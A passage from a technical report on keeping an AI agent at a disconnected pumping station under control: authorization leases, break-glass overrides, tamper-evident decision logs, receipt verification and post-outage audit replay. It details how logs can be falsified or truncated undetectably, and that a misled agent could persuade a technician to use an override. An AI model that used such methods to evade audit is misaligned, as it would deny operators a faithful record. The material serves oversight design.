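1. Download the new bundle, facts and revocations.
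2. Mark every queued order whose inputs have changed.
3. Decide those orders again under the current rules.
4. Send the orders that are still allowed.

If the guard sent the queue first, it would place orders for repairs that the operators had cancelled. It only needs to reopen decisions whose recorded inputs have changed, though. In a test by Bhadane and colleagues with many irrelevant events, a controller that reacted to any change repeated 74 decisions, while one that tracked only the recorded inputs repeated none. The list of inputs must be complete, because a change to a missing input can leave a bad approval in force. Shajari uses a simpler method, a single counter that rises whenever the agent's authority changes. An order approved under an old number needs a completely new authorization.

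Neither method detects a cancellation that hasn't reached the station. The guard can re-evaluate a decision at once when a local event occurs, such as a technician locking a valve. For events at headquarters, it has to limit what the agent may do while the information is old.

### What the agent may do as information ages

Old information matters most for actions that nobody can undo. The table below combines how reversible an action is with the time since the station last received authenticated facts from headquarters. The limits are examples that the operators would have to adjust.

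| Action | Can someone undo it? | Up to 1 day | 1 to 7 days | Over 7 days | Bundle expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor or write a report | Nothing to undo | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Open a valve up to 30 percent | Yes | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Open a valve 31 to 60 percent | Yes, but not any damage from the pressure | Continue | Continue | Require a person on site | Stop |
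| Order a standard part | Usually, for a fee | Continue | Restrict to 200 euros | Require a person on site | Stop |
| Order a custom-made part | No | Restrict to 200 euros | Require a person on site | Stop | Stop |

Reading a sensor never needs a restriction because it doesn't depend on any fact from headquarters. Small valve movements depend mainly on the lockout switch, which the guard reads on site.

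The operators can write these limits as ordinary rules. For example, this rule restricts orders after the first day:

```
// R6: after a day without news, no order above 200 euros
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"order_part",
  resource
)
when { context.price_eur > 200 }
unless { context has hours_since_update && context.hours_since_update < 24 };
```

The guard should count hours from the last signed update, not from the last time the network worked, because a freeze attack can leave the connection working. R6 would need an exception for orders that a person on site has approved. The 24-hour lease would then cover only orders above 200 euros, and a longer lease would cover smaller ones.

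R6 limits each order but not the number of orders. *Bounded Agents* (2026) caps the number of irreversible effects in each session, and the agent can't raise the cap. The station could similarly allow at most one custom-made part per outage.

Requiring a technician on site also relies on old information, because the guard may not have received notice that the technician has been dismissed. The technician's credential therefore needs its own lease. For high-stakes actions, the guard could require two people, though both might hold outdated credentials.

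### When stopping is dangerous

Operators of physical equipment should decide which state is safest when no valid authorization decision is available, and have something simpler than the agent maintain it. Failing closed is the cautious choice for most software, but denying a valve movement leaves the valve where it is, which may burst a pipe if the pressure is rising. Failing open isn't safe either, since an agent without limits could cause the same damage.

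At the station, ordinary control code could keep the pressure within a fixed range, and a mechanical relief valve could open if that code failed. The guard could then deny every request from the agent without stopping the pumps. If the station depends on the agent to stay safe, a lapsed lease can cause an accident, and a longer lease only delays it.

Some emergencies will still fall outside what the designers expected. A technician may need to open valve 2 to 80 percent during a flood, when the policy allows 60 and nobody at headquarters can change it. Security engineers call an override for such cases "break-glass" access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. At the station, it should have these limits:

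- A person starts it with a physical key at the cabinet. The model has no tool that can start or extend it.
- It covers one valve and lasts for one hour.
- It can't place orders, change the policy or release a valve that another technician has locked out.
- It passes through the guard, which records who used it and why, so that the operators can review it after the link returns.

The valve controller needs the override too, because it enforces the 60 percent limit separately. The last item matters because, as Bhadane and colleagues point out, a controller can't act on events it can't observe. If technicians bypassed the guard by wiring the motor directly, the agent might keep sending commands to the same valve.

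An override also lets an intruder with the key bypass the policy. A misled agent could write a report that persuades a technician to use the override. The cabinet should therefore show the actual sensor readings beside the key switch, so that the technician doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

### The precedent of electric-vehicle charging

Public chargers for electric cars already authorize drivers offline, sometimes in underground car parks with a poor signal. The Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP), which connects chargers to their operators' systems, has a local authorization feature that lets an operator send each charger a list of accepted identifiers, such as drivers' card numbers. The charger checks this list when it can't reach the central system. The operator can also choose whether an offline charger serves drivers it doesn't recognize. Serving them is often reasonable because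 a mistake usually costs no more than one unpaid charging session.

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes AI agents that diagnose and repair faults at the charger. Cherifi estimates that a cloud-dependent system would be available only 91.6 percent of the time, mainly because the network in difficult locations works about 92 percent of the time. The design is meant to keep chargers fully working for at least 72 hours offline, and to lose abilities gradually as connections or other resources fail. In controlled tests on 18,000 recorded incidents, the agents resolved 78 percent without human help.

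The agents act without human approval when their confidence in a diagnosis exceeds a learned threshold. That may be a good way to decide whether a repair will work, but it can't replace a lease, because an agent can diagnose a fault correctly when it hasn't received the update that its operator withdrew permission to repair it the day before.

Like the charger, the pumping station can use a local list and a gradual loss of abilities, but it has less margin for error. Its longest outage is more than four times the charger's 72-hour target, and a wrong valve movement can do far more harm than a free charge.

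## Recording decisions so that tampering shows

After a 14-day outage, the operators will want to know what the agent did with its 28,000 calls and why the guard allowed them. Their main evidence is the guard's decision log, which was stored on an unattended computer throughout the outage. No software can stop an intruder who controls that computer from changing the log, but good record-keeping can make most changes detectable.

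### What each record needs

The operators may read a record months later, when the policy and the state of the valve have both changed. The record should let them evaluate the same request again and get the same answer:

```json
{
  "position": 12041,
  "time": "2026-11-09T14:02:11Z",
  "action": { "tool": "adjust_valve", "valve": 2, "opening_pct": 40 },
  "facts": { "locked_out": false, "hours_since_update": 31 },
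  "policy": "bundle 42, sha256:7be1...",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "R2",
  "previous": "sha256:c09d..."
}
```

The recorded action has to be the complete normalized request. The IETF draft *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) cites seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, including the tool, the action requested, the decision and the time. But Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum fields in a later IETF draft leave out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Similarly, the station's operators could not tell from a record of "adjust valve, allowed" which valve the agent asked to adjust or by how much.

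The record should include the facts the guard used, because they can change later. If valve 2 is locked now, only the recorded value shows whether it was free when the guard decided. The record should identify the policy by its digest as well as its version number, in case someone edits the file without renumbering it. Each record's position in the log preserves the order of events even if the clock jumps. The guard should record denials too, since 50 refused attempts to fully open a valve would be worth investigating.

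*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds fields for the outcome, any human approval, and digests of the agent's code and the documents it read. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the form of that reasoning varies between models and some providers may forbid logging it. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one of the paper's simulated incidents, a text search of a plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

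Some records contain personal data, such as a technician's name, that operators may later have to erase. Kodathala encrypts such content and includes only its digest in the chain. Operators can then erase the content without invalidating the chain, and the log still shows that a decision took place.

### Writing first, and the full disk

The guard writes the record before it permits the call. If it moved the valve first, a power cut could leave a movement with no record. When the record comes first, the worst case is a record of a movement that never happened, which the operators can check against the valve's position. The guard should add a second entry when the tool returns. A decision without a result means the call's outcome is unknown, for example because the connection failed just after an order was sent.

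If the guard can't write the record, it should deny the call. Zhou tested this with CATP, the local hook for coding agents, by making the folder for action records read-only, and then the log file. CATP blocked the call both times.

The guard should also deny everything when the disk is full, though the log alone is unlikely to fill it. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, 28,000 entries take 14 MB. However, a faulty agent that sent ten requests a second would write 442 MB a day, and another program could use up the space sooner. The developers should therefore limit the request rate and reserve disk space that only the guard can use, with a small part set aside for emergency overrides. The guard should never overwrite old entries to make room, because an agent could then erase the record of a bad order by requesting thousands of sensor readings. The ordinary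 control code still keeps the pressure in range while the guard denies everything.

### A hash chain by hand

In a hash chain, the digest of each entry depends on the digest before it. Real logs use SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy digest. Each decision is written as a number: the opening or price, followed by 1 for "allow" or 0 for "deny." Its digest is calculated by multiplying the previous digest by 7, adding this number and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

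| Entry | Decision | Number | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow valve 2 to open to 40 percent | 401 | 0 × 7 + 401 = 401 | 401 |
| 2 | Deny valve 2 to open to 80 percent | 800 | 401 × 7 + 800 = 3,607 | 607 |
| 3 | Allow an order for 180 euros | 1801 | 607 × 7 + 1,801 = 6,050 | 050 |

An auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored digests:

| What an intruder does | What the auditor finds |
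|---|---|
| Changes entry 2 to "allow" | Entry 2 gives 608, but the log has 607 |
| Changes entry 2 and its digest | Entry 3 gives 057, but the log has 050 |
| Deletes entry 2 | Entry 3 gives 608, but the log has 050 |
| Swaps entries 1 and 2 | The first entry gives 800, but the log has 607 |
| Changes entry 3 to 18 euros, and its digest to 430 | Nothing wrong |
| Deletes entry 3 | Nothing wrong |
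| Changes entry 2 and recalculates both later digests | Nothing wrong |

Deleting the newest entry goes unnoticed because no later entry depends on it. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain." If someone deletes entry 3 from a three-entry log, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid log, as they did before entry 3 was added.

SHA-256 would not change any of these results. It stops an intruder from finding a different entry with the same digest, which is easy when there are only 1,000 possible digests. But calculating a digest requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can recalculate the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, without recalculating the chain. The chain exposed every change except the edit and the deletion at the last entry.

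### Checkpoints held elsewhere

A checkpoint is a copy of the log's newest digest and entry count, kept off the device. If headquarters holds "3 entries, digest 050", an auditor can detect all three changes that the chain didn't reveal. The log has only two entries after the deletion, and its last digest after the edits is 430 or 057 instead of 050.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the device made it. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints at entries 200 and 400. Cutting the log to 550 or 350 entries left a chain that passed CATP's own check. An auditor who held the checkpoint at 400 could detect the cut to 350 because the log was now too short, but could not detect the cut to 550 because no checkpoint covered the last 200 entries.

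The interval between checkpoints can therefore depend on the level of risk. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk uses and one at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

An intruder could also keep two valid logs and show each to a different auditor. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the chain alone never exposed such a fork, but checkpoints on a public blockchain always did. In *NovaFabric* (2026), several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. A blockchain is most useful when two organisations are in dispute and haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The three stations have one operator, so a server at headquarters is enough.

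### Keys that change after every entry

Checkpoints can't leave the station during an outage, but the guard can still protect entries it has already written. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give each entry its own key. The log starts with a secret key *A*₀, which the operators also hold. For entry *j*, with chain digest *yⱼ*, the guard computes:

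- the entry's tag: *zⱼ* = HMAC(*Aⱼ*, *yⱼ*)
- the next key: *Aⱼ₊₁* = hash(*Aⱼ*)

The guard stores the tag with the entry and permanently erases *Aⱼ*. Suppose an intruder takes over the guard after entry 20,000 and finds key *A*₂₀₀₀₁. Changing entry 15,000 would require a new tag made with *A*₁₅₀₀₀, and the intruder can't reverse the hash to recover that key. The operators can calculate every key from *A*₀, so they would detect the change. Schneier and Kelsey also derive an encryption key from each *Aⱼ*, so the intruder can't read the earlier entries either.

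The intruder can still delete entries. If they remove everything after entry 19,900, they can't write a valid replacement for entry 19,901, so the log stops there. Schneier and Kelsey have the device write a closing entry at the end of each log, so a missing one is suspicious. But a power cut at the pumping station would also leave a log without a closing entry. Only a checkpoint can show that later entries existed.

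No key protects entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the guard writes. They could record a fake attack hours after the real one to mislead investigators.

Overwriting a key on a memory card may also fail to erase it, because the card often keeps old copies of the data. It is safer to hold the current key only in working memory and start a new log with a fresh key after each restart. The guard can encrypt the new starting key with the operators' public key and store the result for them.

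### Logs shaped like trees

To prove that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, the device must send every entry between that entry and the checkpoint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the digests in a tree instead. The device hashes the entries' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, covers the whole log and serves as the checkpoint.

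In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three digests: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor combines them with entry 3 and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB. The station's 28,000 entries would need at most 15 digests, or 480 bytes.

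The tree also allows a short proof that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. If each branch stores the highest order price below it, the device can also prove that it has returned every recorded order above 500 euros, because the auditor can see that the skipped branches contain no order above that price.

These methods help only if someone checks the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that whoever controls a device can tamper freely with any part of the log they know nobody will audit. A tree is optional for the pumping station because its whole log is only 14 MB. A tree would be more useful on a very slow link or at a site with thousands of agents.

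### CATP, from decision to offline check

CATP connects these parts in a working program. Its records rely on commitments, which are SHA-256 digests that fix an object's content. Before hashing, CATP sorts the object's fields, so that the same content always gives the same digest, and adds a label such as "action" or "policy", so that nobody can pass off one kind of commitment as another. The process then runs as follows:

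1. **Decide.** The runtime announces a tool call, and an adapter normalizes it. CATP locks the log, loads the policy and applies the first rule that matches.
2. **Commit.** It computes one commitment to that policy and one to the complete normalized action. It leaves out the runtime's raw message, which may contain secrets.
3. **Store the action.** It writes the full action to a separate file and forces it to disk.
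4. **Extend the chain.** It adds an entry with the tool, decision, matched rule, reason, time, a short summary, both commitments and the previous entry's commitment. It forces the entry to disk too.
5. **Answer.** Only now does it return the decision to the runtime.
6. **Issue a receipt.** When someone later asks for proof of a decision, CATP checks the chain and exports the day's entries up to that decision, with the full action. It then signs a receipt that contains a digest of the export and the main fields of the entry.
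7. **Verify offline.** The auditor checks the signature, the export's digest, the chain, the chosen entry and the full action. The auditor also checks that every field copied into the receipt matches the entry, and can compare a copy of the policy with its commitment.

The receipt copies the policy commitment from the log entry, not from the current policy file. If the station allowed an opening of 55 percent under bundle 41, the receipt would still show bundle 41 after bundle 42 had lowered the limit to 40 percent. The auditor can check the receipt without a network connection, but has to get the public key from a trusted source. A key that arrives with the receipt doesn't prove that the receipt is genuine, because a forger would send their own key too.

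CATP keeps a separate chain for each agent and day. If the station did the same, it should begin each day's chain with the previous day's last digest, so that nobody could remove a whole day unnoticed.

CATP's signing key doesn't change after each entry, so an intruder who copied it could sign false receipts with old dates. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a defence for signed receipts in general. After a key is stolen, the auditor trusts only receipts that reached an independent public log before the operators revoked the key, whatever dates the receipts carry. During a network outage, a witness at the station would have to provide the independent record of time instead.

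### What CATP's tests found

Zhou first tested whether the verifier would detect a receipt that contradicted its own evidence. The 13 cases included one valid receipt and 12 with something missing or inconsistent. All 13 had genuine signatures from a temporary key. The verifier got eight cases right. It wrongly accepted five receipts in which the decision, tool, reason, matched rule or time differed from the log entry, so a receipt that recorded "deny" could pass when the entry recorded "allow".

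The signatures and digests had worked correctly, but the verifier never compared those five fields. After Zhou added the comparisons, all 13 cases gave the correct result on the same files. An outsider couldn't have exploited the flaw without the signing key, but a faulty or dishonest signer could have.

One of the 13 cases shows why the record must contain the full action. Zhou created two actions that had identical 200-character summaries but differed in a hidden field, then swapped one for the other and signed the receipt again. The verifier detected the swap because it checks the complete action, but an auditor who read only the summaries would have missed it.

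A second test ran 29 scenarios, some of them controls that should succeed:

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed requests | 5 | CATP blocks a call with an empty tool name |
| Policy | 2 | CATP blocks a call when the policy file is invalid |
| Altered logs | 4 | The check fails after someone reverses a decision |
| Receipts | 6 | The verifier rejects a receipt reused for another action |
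| Simultaneous calls | 2 | Twenty calls at once leave one chain with all 20 entries |
| Storage and evidence files | 10 | CATP refuses to export an entry whose action file has changed |

All 29 matched Zhou's expectation, but CATP did not detect every attack. In one scenario, Zhou deleted the newest entries and the log still passed the check, as expected. Zhou also ran 32 smaller tests of how CATP writes to disk, some with simulated disk errors, and all 32 passed. None of the tests cut the power to a real computer during a write, which is the most worrying failure for the pumping station.

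### What the evidence can't show

A valid log entry shows that the guard recorded a decision, but not that the valve moved. The motor may have jammed, or someone may have disconnected it.

A valid hash chain also doesn't show that the computer recorded events accurately. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's program, then made the program falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the record after the program wrote it.

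Omissions also happen by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. For example, when the model sent several tool calls at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Zhao proves that no check of the log alone can rule out an omission. For example, an agent might order two parts with permission, or it might order the same two plus a third without permission and leave the third out of the log. The logs would be identical in both cases, including their signatures and checkpoints, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell which happened. A single bad entry can still prove that the agent broke a rule. To prove that it broke none, the auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators don't control.

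For this reason, Dai and colleagues kept a second record, outside the agent's program, of everything that passed between the program and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The station already has part of this protection because the guard's log is separate from the agent's conversation history. Comparing them can expose a fault in the agent's program, but not an intruder who controls the whole computer.

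Evidence about physical effects has to come from somewhere else, such as a flow meter that could sign its own readings. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) links each reading to the previous one and to another several steps back, so that auditors can still verify the record after some readings are lost. Figuera proposes that the service receiving a request sign a receipt for it, so the parts supplier could sign one for each order. Figuera admits that services have little reason to do this yet and could collude with the agent's operator.

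### A witness at the station

During an outage, the unprotected part of the log grows by 2,000 entries a day. An intruder on the last day could delete two weeks of decisions, and the remaining log would still match the last checkpoint at headquarters. A witness closer to the station can hold newer checkpoints:

| Who holds the checkpoint | How often | Entries an intruder could delete unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
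| Headquarters | Only while the link works | Up to 28,000 |
| A visiting technician's phone | Weekly | Up to 14,000 |
| A small printer in the cabinet | Hourly | About 83 |
| Another station, by local radio | Every ten minutes | About 14 |
| A second device on a cable | After every entry | Only the one in progress |

Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose in the 1980s, when he was tracking an intruder. Someone who breaks in over a network can't erase paper. Printing a one-line checkpoint every hour for 14 days would take only 336 lines.

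The second device gives the best protection and can be very simple. It should accept new entries over the cable, refuse any that don't extend the chain, and have no command for deleting or replacing stored entries. It should store the complete entries as well as their digests, because a digest can prove that an entry existed but can't restore it, and 14 MB fits on almost any device. Schneier and Kelsey note that their changing keys are unnecessary when a trusted machine is always reachable and can receive each entry immediately. The cable makes this possible inside the station, as long as the second device stays trustworthy.

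The guard should permit orders and valve openings above 30 percent only after the witness confirms the entry. For sensor readings, it can send entries in batches. If the witness fails, the guard should deny the high-risk actions and continue with the rest.

An intruder who opens the cabinet can reach both devices, so a witness at another site is useful. Schneier and Kelsey describe how machines can cross-link their logs. Station 1 sends its newest digest and the time to station 2. Station 2 checks the time, writes the digest in its own log and replies with its own newest digest, which station 1 records. To hide a change at station 1, an intruder would then have to alter station 2's log as well. If station 2 regains its link first, it can also deliver station 1's checkpoint to headquarters.

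After a power cut, the guard and the witness may hold different numbers of entries. If the guard has a few more, it probably lost power before sending them and can resend them. If the witness has more, the guard has lost entries that were already on its disk, because of a fault or a deletion. The guard should then deny orders and large valve movements, and leave both copies untouched for the operators.

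## Returning decision logs to a central audit

When the link returns after 14 days, the station holds a log of 28,000 records that headquarters has never seen. At about 1 kB each, the records take up 28 MB. The station has to deliver all of them, though the link may fail again partway through. Once they arrive, headquarters can compare the guard's decisions with facts that never reached the station, such as a dismissal or a cancelled repair.

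### From the station's disk to headquarters

The log can serve as its own upload queue, because the guard already forces each record to disk before it permits a call. A small program, the uploader, only has to remember the last record that headquarters confirmed. It can run under the updater's account, with permission to read the log but not to change it. Delivery takes seven steps:

1. **Send the newest checkpoint.** It is so short that it gets through even if the link lasts only a few seconds. After that, nobody at the station can rewrite the outage unnoticed.
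2. **Send the records in batches, oldest first.** With 500 records in each, there are 56 batches. At 64 kilobits a second, one batch takes about a minute and the whole log about an hour, so the station should download its new policy and revocations first.
3. **Store and verify.** Headquarters writes each batch to its own disk, recalculates the hash chain and compares the end of the log with the checkpoint.
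4. **Acknowledge.** Headquarters replies with the highest position up to which it holds every record. It signs the reply, because the station will delete records on the strength of it and an attacker on the link could otherwise forge one.
5. **Remove duplicates.** Headquarters discards any record it already has.
6. **Mark gaps.** It notes which positions are missing.
7. **Delete locally.** The guard deletes acknowledged records after a safety margin, perhaps a month, and keeps the last digest so that the chain can continue.

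Duplicates are normal, because an acknowledgement can get lost after headquarters has stored the batch. Aserto's *Decision Logs* describes a commercial decision engine that runs at remote sites. If the engine has persistent storage, after a restart it sends its unsent logs and re-sends any that the server hasn't acknowledged. Headquarters can recognise a repeated record by its station and position. If two different records have the same station and position, headquarters should keep both and investigate, because someone may have rewritten the log or restored an old copy of the disk.

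### What Open Policy Agent sends

The station's Cedar engine needs a custom uploader, but Open Policy Agent (OPA) has one built in. OPA's *Decision Logs* explains that OPA collects its decisions as events and posts them to a server in compressed batches. Each event contains a unique `decision_id`, labels for the OPA instance, the revision of each policy bundle, the policy path, the full input, the result, the client's address and the time. If the rules have identifiers, the event also lists the identifiers of those that OPA evaluated successfully. The event is similar to the guard's own record, but it does not include a digest of the previous event.

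If the server returns anything other than a success code, Open Policy Agent (OPA) requeues the batch of decision logs and retries at the next upload, with exponentially growing delays. By default, OPA waits 5 to 10 minutes between uploads and limits each message to 32,768 bytes after compression, according to its configuration reference.

Four features can reduce what the server receives:

| Feature | What OPA does | Consequence for an audit |
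|---|---|---|
| Mask rule | Erases or replaces chosen fields before upload | The event lists the affected fields |
| Drop rule | Discards every event that meets a condition | The auditor never learns that the event existed |
| `max_decisions_per_second` | Discards events above a set rate | Records go missing at the busiest moments, which may include an attack |
| Buffer limit | Discards the oldest events when the buffer is full | The start of an outage disappears |

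The station's operators should keep the log entries for both permitted sensor readings and valve movements, even though a drop rule for the readings would save a lot of traffic. A reading often explains the valve movement that followed it.

Developers who use Cerbos's embedded engine have to write the whole system for delivering decision logs. The engine passes each decision, with its request and response, to a function called `onDecision`, and sends nothing to Cerbos or anyone else. There is no log unless the developer supplies this function. The function runs after the engine has decided, and it should force the record to disk before the program runs the tool.

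### How 18,000 records can disappear

OPA offers two kinds of buffer. The default, `size`, measures its contents in bytes and has no limit unless the operator sets one. The alternative, `event`, counts events and has a default limit of 10,000. (The same entry in the reference also gives 100 as the default, so an operator should set the number explicitly.)

At the station, a buffer of 10,000 events would fill in five days. Each new event would then replace the oldest one. When the link returned on day 14, OPA would hold the records from the last five days and would have lost the 18,000 from the first nine.

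The default buffer avoids this loss, because 28 MB fits easily in a Raspberry Pi's memory. But neither buffer survives a restart. Open Policy Agent's *package logs* describes both as in-memory, and the current settings include an option to save policy bundles to disk but not these buffers. In GitHub's *Decision Log fault tolerance*, a team that wanted to use the logs for auditing reported that a crash loses everything in the buffer. A power cut at the end of day 13 would therefore erase 26,000 records, more than the small buffer would have discarded.

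An unlimited buffer can also cause the crash. Another OPA user pointed out on GitHub that if the log server can't keep up, the buffer grows until the operating system kills OPA for using too much memory, and the decisions are lost anyway.

An operator who uses OPA at a disconnected site therefore needs a buffer on disk. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* documents one for Enterprise OPA, an extended version of OPA, and calls it "safe across service restarts". For the station, the configuration could begin like this:

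```yaml
decision_logs:
  plugin: eopa_dl
plugins:
  eopa_dl:
    buffer:
      type: disk                         # the default is "memory"
      path: /var/lib/guard/decisions.db  # the agent's account can't write here
    output:
      - type: console                    # complete records for the station
      # add an output for headquarters, with its own mask
```

Styra's sample puts the buffer in `/var/tmp`, a shared folder for temporary files and a poor place to keep evidence. Enterprise OPA also has an `unbuffered` mode, which withholds each answer until every output has stored the record. This matches the guard's practice of writing the record first, as long as every output is local. If headquarters were one of the outputs, the agent would stop at the first call after the link failed.

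### How headquarters would notice the loss

Suppose the link fails after record 10,000 and the station then loses the next 18,000. The first new record to reach headquarters is number 28,001, and its `previous` digest doesn't match record 10,000. Headquarters stores a marker in place of the missing records:

```json
{
  "station": "station-1",
  "missing_from": 10001,
  "missing_to": 28000,
  "digest_before_gap": "sha256:4be9...",
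  "digest_expected_at_end": "sha256:a17c..."
}
```

The records after the gap still form a valid chain among themselves. If the second device in the cabinet has copies of the missing records, headquarters can check whether they fit the gap. Record 10,001 must contain the digest of record 10,000, and the digest of record 28,000 must match the one in record 28,001. If the newest records were missing instead, only the checkpoint would reveal the loss.

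Ordinary OPA events don't reveal a gap as clearly, because each `decision_id` is unique but the identifiers have no order. Events can include `req_id`, a number that increases with each request, but OPA adds it only when it runs as a server with sufficiently detailed logging. A jump in that number may also come from requests that produced no decision. An operator can fix this by having the hook add its own counter to the input, which OPA copies into the event. Drop rules would leave gaps in this counter that look like lost events, which is another reason to avoid such rules.

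### Replaying the outage

Headquarters should evaluate each request twice. The first replay uses the policy and facts named in the record, so it should give the recorded answer. If a Rego rule queried a server, though, the server may reply differently during the replay. OPA can save the original reply in the record, but omits it if it would make the record too large to upload. Cedar rules can't query servers, so a complete record is enough to replay their decisions.

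The second replay uses the policy, revocations and other facts that were in force at headquarters when the agent made the call. Headquarters therefore has to keep every old version of these and record when each took effect. If it used today's rules, it would flag orders that were proper at the time.

| First replay | Second replay | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the record | Matches the record | The outage made no difference |
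| Matches the record | Differs | The guard applied its rules correctly to old information |
| Differs | Either | The guard is faulty or the record is false, so the operators should investigate before relying on the log |

Suppose that on day 2 of the outage, headquarters issued bundle 42, with its 40 percent limit for valve 2, and dismissed a technician. On day 4 it cancelled a repair. The second replay might then produce this list:

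| Record | Day | Request | At the station | At headquarters | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,210 | 3 | Open valve 2 to 55 percent | Allowed | Deny, because the limit is 40 | Inspect the valve for wear |
| 19,870 | 5 | Order a 180-euro seal for the cancelled repair | Allowed | Deny | Cancel the order if the supplier already has it |
| 27,400 | 9 | Order a 250-euro filter | Denied, with nobody on site to approve it | Allow | Order it now |
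| 30,115 | 11 | Open valve 2 to 15 percent from the dismissed technician's laptop | Allowed | Deny | Find out what else the technician did there |

The third row shows a different kind of error, in which the guard refused work that headquarters would have approved. The number of these refusals shows how much acceptable work the offline restrictions block. If the list contains hundreds of them and few wrong approvals, the operators could consider longer leases.

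Headquarters can use a replay to check individual decisions, but not to reconstruct what would have happened if a decision had been different. If the guard had refused the 55 percent opening on day 3, the agent would have tried something else, and every later record might be different. When headquarters checks the budget rule, it should therefore count all the money the stations spent, including money spent on orders it would have refused.

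### Deciding what to undo

The operators should start with the actions that will soon be impossible to undo. A supplier may ship the unwanted seal tonight, while the valve can wait for an inspection. Some effects are permanent, such as wear on the valve or someone having already read a report, and the operators can only deal with the consequences.

A person should decide on each correction after looking at the current state. By the time headquarters sees record 15,210, the agent has made another 22,790 calls. A program that automatically moved valve 2 back to 40 percent might open it further or undo an adjustment a technician made yesterday.

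Each correction should pass through the guard as a new request and get its own record. Nobody should change the old record from "allow" to "deny", because that would break the chain and hide what the agent did.

### Clocks that disagree

Positions put one station's records in order even if its clock is wrong, but they can't order records from different stations, which have no shared numbering. Suppose stations 1 and 2 pump into the same pipe and the operators want to know which opened its valve first. Station 1's log gives 10:05 and station 2's gives 10:02. Sorting by time puts station 2 first, which may be wrong if either clock is off.

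Headquarters can correct this using the checkpoints the stations exchange by radio. If station 1 sent a checkpoint after it opened its valve, and station 2 recorded that checkpoint before opening its own, station 1 opened first, and its clock must be more than three minutes ahead of station 2's. If no checkpoint passed between the two events and the clocks may be minutes apart, headquarters should record the order as unknown.

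Headquarters can also compare each station's clock with its own when the link returns. A clock that was right at the start and is 28 seconds fast after 14 days has probably gained two seconds a day, and headquarters can adjust the logged times accordingly. This fails if the clock jumped during a power cut, so the guard should record every restart and every change to the clock.

Clock errors affect the replay too. If a station's clock may be up to three hours slow, headquarters can't be sure which policy was in force for about 250 calls around each policy change. It can replay those calls under both versions and have a person examine only those where the two answers differ. Clock errors don't affect the parts budget, because each station can spend only its own share and the total is the same whatever order the spending is counted in.

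### One-way links

Some sites have a gateway that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis assign permanently installed gateways of this kind to regime C3, where they can bring signed updates into the site. The decision log can't leave through a gateway that only lets data in, so someone has to carry it out on removable media.

A station behind an outward-only gateway can upload its log but can never receive an acknowledgement. It should therefore send every batch several times, hours apart, so that one fault doesn't destroy all the copies. If one transmission in a hundred failed and the failures were independent, three attempts would leave a one-in-a-million chance of losing a given batch. Headquarters can find gaps from the positions, but it can't ask for a missing batch. On the next visit, a technician has to bring the list of missing records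 and the signed acknowledgement that lets the guard delete the rest.

It may be easier to audit an air-gapped site's log locally than to send it to a central audit. An auditor could bring the history of policies and revocations on removable media, run both replays there and leave with only the results. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis likewise expect the emphasis to shift towards the integrity of local audits as sites become more isolated.

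### Devices that never return

A flood may destroy the station's computer, or a thief may take it. The operators need a deadline for assuming the worst. They could send someone after 21 days without contact, because the station's policy bundle will have expired by then. If the computer is gone, they should do the following:

- Revoke its keys and the supplier's password.
- Mark everything after the last known checkpoint as unknown. The absence of records doesn't mean that the agent did nothing.
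- Treat the station's share of the budget as spent until the supplier confirms which orders it received.
- Collect evidence from elsewhere, such as flow meters further down the pipe and checkpoints at the other stations.

A checkpoint from another station shows how many records the lost log held at that time, but not their contents. If the computer turns up later, the operators can import its log as evidence. They should reinstall the computer before using it again, because they don't know who has had access to it.

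### Masking without breaking the chain

Some records identify people, such as a technician who approved an order. OPA can remove a name before upload. The operator writes a rule that returns the field's location, for example `/input/technician`. OPA then deletes the field and adds its location to a list called `erased`. OPA can delete fields only from the input, the result and the saved replies from outside functions, so the client's address in `requested_by` stays in the event.

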